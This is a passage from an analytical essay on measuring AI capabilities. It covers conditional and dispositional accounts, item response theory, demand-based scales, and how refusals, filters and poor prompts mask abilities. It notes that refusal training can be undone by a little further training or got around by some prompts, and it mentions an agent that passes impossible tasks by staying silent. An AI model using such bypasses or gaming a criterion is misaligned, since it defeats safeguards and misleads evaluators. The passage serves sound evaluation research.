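The phrase "some background conditions" causes a different problem, because it doesn't limit which conditions an evaluator can choose. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, and treat the prompt, the harness and even the program that splits text into tokens as background conditions. They want evaluators to find the best conditions for each model, because a prompt that suits one model may hinder another. But an evaluator could abuse this freedom by writing a prompt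 that contains the answer.

They answer that the conditional clause excludes such prompts. If the prompt contains "57" and the question changes to 24 + 34, a model that copies the number will still answer 57, and the evaluator will discard the output.

But this doesn't work for every harness. Suppose the harness sends each sum to a calculator and puts the result in the prompt, and the model copies it. The model's answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when the wording changes, so the model meets both conditions even though the calculator did the addition.

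An evaluator could expose the model's copying by making the calculator return 61 for 23 + 34 instead of 57. If the model answers 61, its passes in this harness are no evidence that it can add. Answering 61 doesn't prove that it can't add, though, since a good accountant might also trust a calculator. The evaluator can find out by testing the model without the calculator.

Harding and Sharadin also suggest treating anything that stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and accept that complex software around a model may create a new model. The model and calculator together can add. A company that will use the whole system can rely on its score, but a claim about the model alone requires testing it in a harness that doesn't supply any of the solution.

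On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's higher score is reasonable evidence of the model's own ability, because the harness mainly preserved what the model had already worked out. Claude Opus 4.6's 97.1% on one game is weaker evidence, because the harness used there may have supplied strategies.

Searching for the best conditions can also make luck look like skill. Suppose a model guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions, and an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts that each produce a new set of guesses. The evaluator can expect about 20 of the prompts (2%) to score at least 75% by chance and so seem to work. Testing the best prompt on new questions would show whether it really works.

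### Capabilities as dispositions

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) start from dispositions rather than from trying. We measure how fragile a glass is by finding the force that breaks it. They think we should likewise measure a capability by how success changes as a task becomes more demanding. They distinguish capabilities from propensities, which vary with incentives. For example, a model may be more likely to give harmful advice when the user offers a moral justification.

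They write the probability of a behaviour *v* as

*p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*)

where *π* stands for the conditions that affect the behaviour and *θ* for the properties of the system. The evaluator first decides which system to test, since a model with a safety filter is a different system from the model alone. The next step is to propose which conditions matter and to measure them without looking at the system's results. The evaluator then varies the conditions and records how often the system succeeds.

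For arithmetic, the conditions might be the number of digits, the number of steps, and how often the solver has to carry a digit. A model might add three-digit numbers almost perfectly but fail more often as the numbers get longer. Without knowing what happens inside the model, the evaluator could report that pattern as the measurement, or summarise it as the length of the longest numbers the model usually adds correctly.

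An average score doesn't show this pattern. Voudouris and colleagues compare using one to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips a piece of chocolate, two people's hands, and five marked tubes of unknown liquids into the tea. The chocolate may melt, each person may flinch, and each liquid may pass its mark. If five of the eight react, the tea's temperature is "62.5%". Hotter tea will tend to get a higher number, but a different set of objects would give a different result for the same tea.

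This comparison is fair when someone reads a mathematics score as an amount of mathematical ability. It is a weaker objection when a buyer only wants to know which model does better on the buyer's own work. If the questions are a good sample of that work, the buyer can judge from the average scores without any theory of what makes the questions hard.

### The reply from latent-variable models

Voudouris and colleagues also criticise item response theory, which estimates a system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance that a system with ability *θ* passes a question of difficulty *b* is

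*P* = e^(*θ* − *b*)/(1 + e^(*θ* − *b*))

A system has a 50% chance when its ability equals the difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher.

They object that when researchers estimate both numbers from test results alone, a high *b* means only that many systems failed the question. Two questions can be equally difficult for unrelated reasons, and nobody can use *b* to write a new question of the same difficulty. The estimates also shift when researchers add or remove other systems, although a system's ability can't depend on which others took the test.

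However, the complaint applies only to item response models without a theory of difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues accept that psychologists often have one. In some memory tests, for example, a theory predicts which distractions will make a list harder to recall. The best reply for someone who uses latent-variable models is therefore to build the conditions into the model. The linear logistic test model does this by calculating difficulty from a question's features:

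*b* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + …

Each *q* is a feature that the evaluator can count, and each *w* is a weight estimated from data. If each digit adds 0.5 to the difficulty of a sum and each carry adds 0.8, a new sum with four digits and two carries has a difficulty of 2.0 + 1.6 = 3.6. The evaluator can calculate this before any system has tried the sum.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, favour a different method but agree that this model can make predictions about new questions. They add in the supplement that the model gives each system only one ability and that its weights can change depending on which systems supply the data. They also mention extensions with several abilities, though researchers have hardly used most of these on AI.

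The dependence on other systems seems a weaker objection than the lack of a theory. An estimate can depend on other systems even if the ability itself doesn't, just as the marks on a thermometer depend on the ice and boiling water its maker used. Evaluators could fix the weights with one group of models and check whether those weights predict the results of later models. If they don't, the features probably leave out something important.

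So the dispositional view allows latent variables, but it rules out calling a factor "reasoning" only because the factor fits a table of scores. Voudouris and colleagues admit that their approach lacks a mature theory of what makes tasks hard for language models. Until there is one, both approaches depend on guesses about which features to measure.

### Success plotted against demands

The study by Zhou and colleagues in *Nature* is the largest attempt covered here to measure the conditions separately from the results. It isn't independent support for the view of Voudouris and colleagues, because José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both papers.

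The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, or the time a person would need. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and examples for each level. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. For a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those that five people had settled on, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

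The team then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Unlike its average score, a model's ability should not depend on the mix of questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which averaged 62% on a set of questions dominated by knowledge of natural sciences. If evaluators repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times in the set, the average would fall below 40%, but the model's estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

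This helps explain results that otherwise seem to conflict. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning, while the OlymMATH questions are around 4 or even 5. The model's ability is 4.5 on the quantitative scale and 4.3 on the logical scale. Asking how demanding a problem the model can solve is more useful than asking whether it can "reason".

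The researchers also used the demand ratings to predict which questions each model would pass. The AUROC of these predictions averaged about 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Random guessing would score 0.5. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new ones. An average score can't predict which questions a model will pass, because it gives every question the same chance of being passed.

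These predictions support the ratings more than they support the 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model on the ratings, without using the model's estimated abilities. They also expected much of the predictive power to come from how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess. The time a question takes can predict failure without showing which ability the model lacks.

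The study also doesn't vary one demand while holding the others fixed. For each level of a demand, it uses questions on which no other demand is higher, though others may be equally high. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the curves therefore depend on how demands occur together in their questions. A curve labelled "logical reasoning" may partly reflect the difficulty of learning new concepts, since the ratings for these two demands are strongly correlated.

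Few good questions exist at the top level, so the researchers estimate abilities above 5 by extending the curve, assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. These estimates are much less certain than those in the middle of the scale.

Plotting success against demands also doesn't make up for a bad criterion. Suppose evaluators rated τ-bench's impossible requests by how many fare rules an agent has to combine. A competent agent would fail more often as the number of rules increased, but the silent agent would pass at every level, so any ability estimate based on its curve would rank it above all the real agents. The flat curve should make evaluators suspicious, and they could confirm the problem by making the ticket refundable, since the silent agent would then fail.

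### Refusals and poor prompts as masks

A model can fail at a task for a reason that leaves its ability intact. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a filter that blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. The deployed system can't produce harmful text, but the model inside it still has the general ability. Voudouris and colleagues compare the filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box, which can still break if someone shakes the box hard enough. They therefore think safety evaluators may need to test the model without its filters.

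Refusals can mask an ability in a similar way. Developers often train models on human ratings of the models' answers, partly to prevent harmful ones. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly makes a model less likely to try, and hardly changes its chance of success when it does. The training leaves most of the model's parameters nearly unchanged, a little further training can undo it, and some prompts get around it.

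A poor prompt can hide an ability too. Adding a few solved examples may show the model which task it is supposed to do, so that it tries more often. According to Harding and Sharadin, asking it to reason step by step instead raises its chance of success when it tries. Elicitation is the search for prompts and settings that bring out an ability. If a model succeeds only when it can write out its steps, we can describe its ability accurately by saying so, as we would for a person who needs paper to do long division.

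On the conditional analysis, a high score can show that a model has an ability, because reliable success in one set of conditions is enough, provided that the outputs were attempts. A low score is not enough to show inability, because an evaluator would have to rule out success in every set of conditions, including prompts that nobody has thought of.

If a model refuses 80 of the 100 cyberattack tasks in a test and passes 18 of the other 20, it scores 18% but passes 90% of the tasks it tried. The 90% may be too high for the whole set if the model refused the harder tasks. Depending on how it would have done on the 80 it refused, it could pass anywhere from 18 to 98 of the 100. Reporting only the 18% would be a serious mistake if the purpose is to decide whether the model is dangerous.

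The likelihood ratio for a failure shows how much a mask weakens the evidence against an ability. Suppose a model with the ability passes a task 90% of the time without a mask, and a model without the ability passes 5% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that a model has the ability by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If a mask makes the capable model fail four out of five tasks it would otherwise pass, its pass rate falls to 18%, and a failure divides the odds by only 0.95/0.82, or about 1.2. More failures with the same prompt may add little evidence, because one mask could have caused all of them.

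Evaluators can make a low score more informative by checking that the model tried, using very different prompts, and giving the model a small amount of further training on the task. Harding and Sharadin regard success after very little training as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. If the model still fails, a mask becomes a less likely explanation for the low score, though the training may have been poor.

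The pattern of failures can also help show why a model fails. If a model adds three-digit numbers correctly but fails on eight-digit numbers with the same prompt, the prompt is probably not the cause. A refusal to do any arithmetic is not the cause either, because the model would then fail on both. This reasoning is weaker if the model refuses harder tasks more often, for example because it gives up on long ones.

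Evaluators can't run the real task for some dangerous abilities. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks with the same demands and using the resulting curve to predict performance on the dangerous ones, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This requires knowing which demands the two kinds of task share. The predictions in the *Nature* study were noticeably worse on new benchmarks than on familiar ones, so for now a low estimate from this method would be a weak reason to release a model without safeguards.
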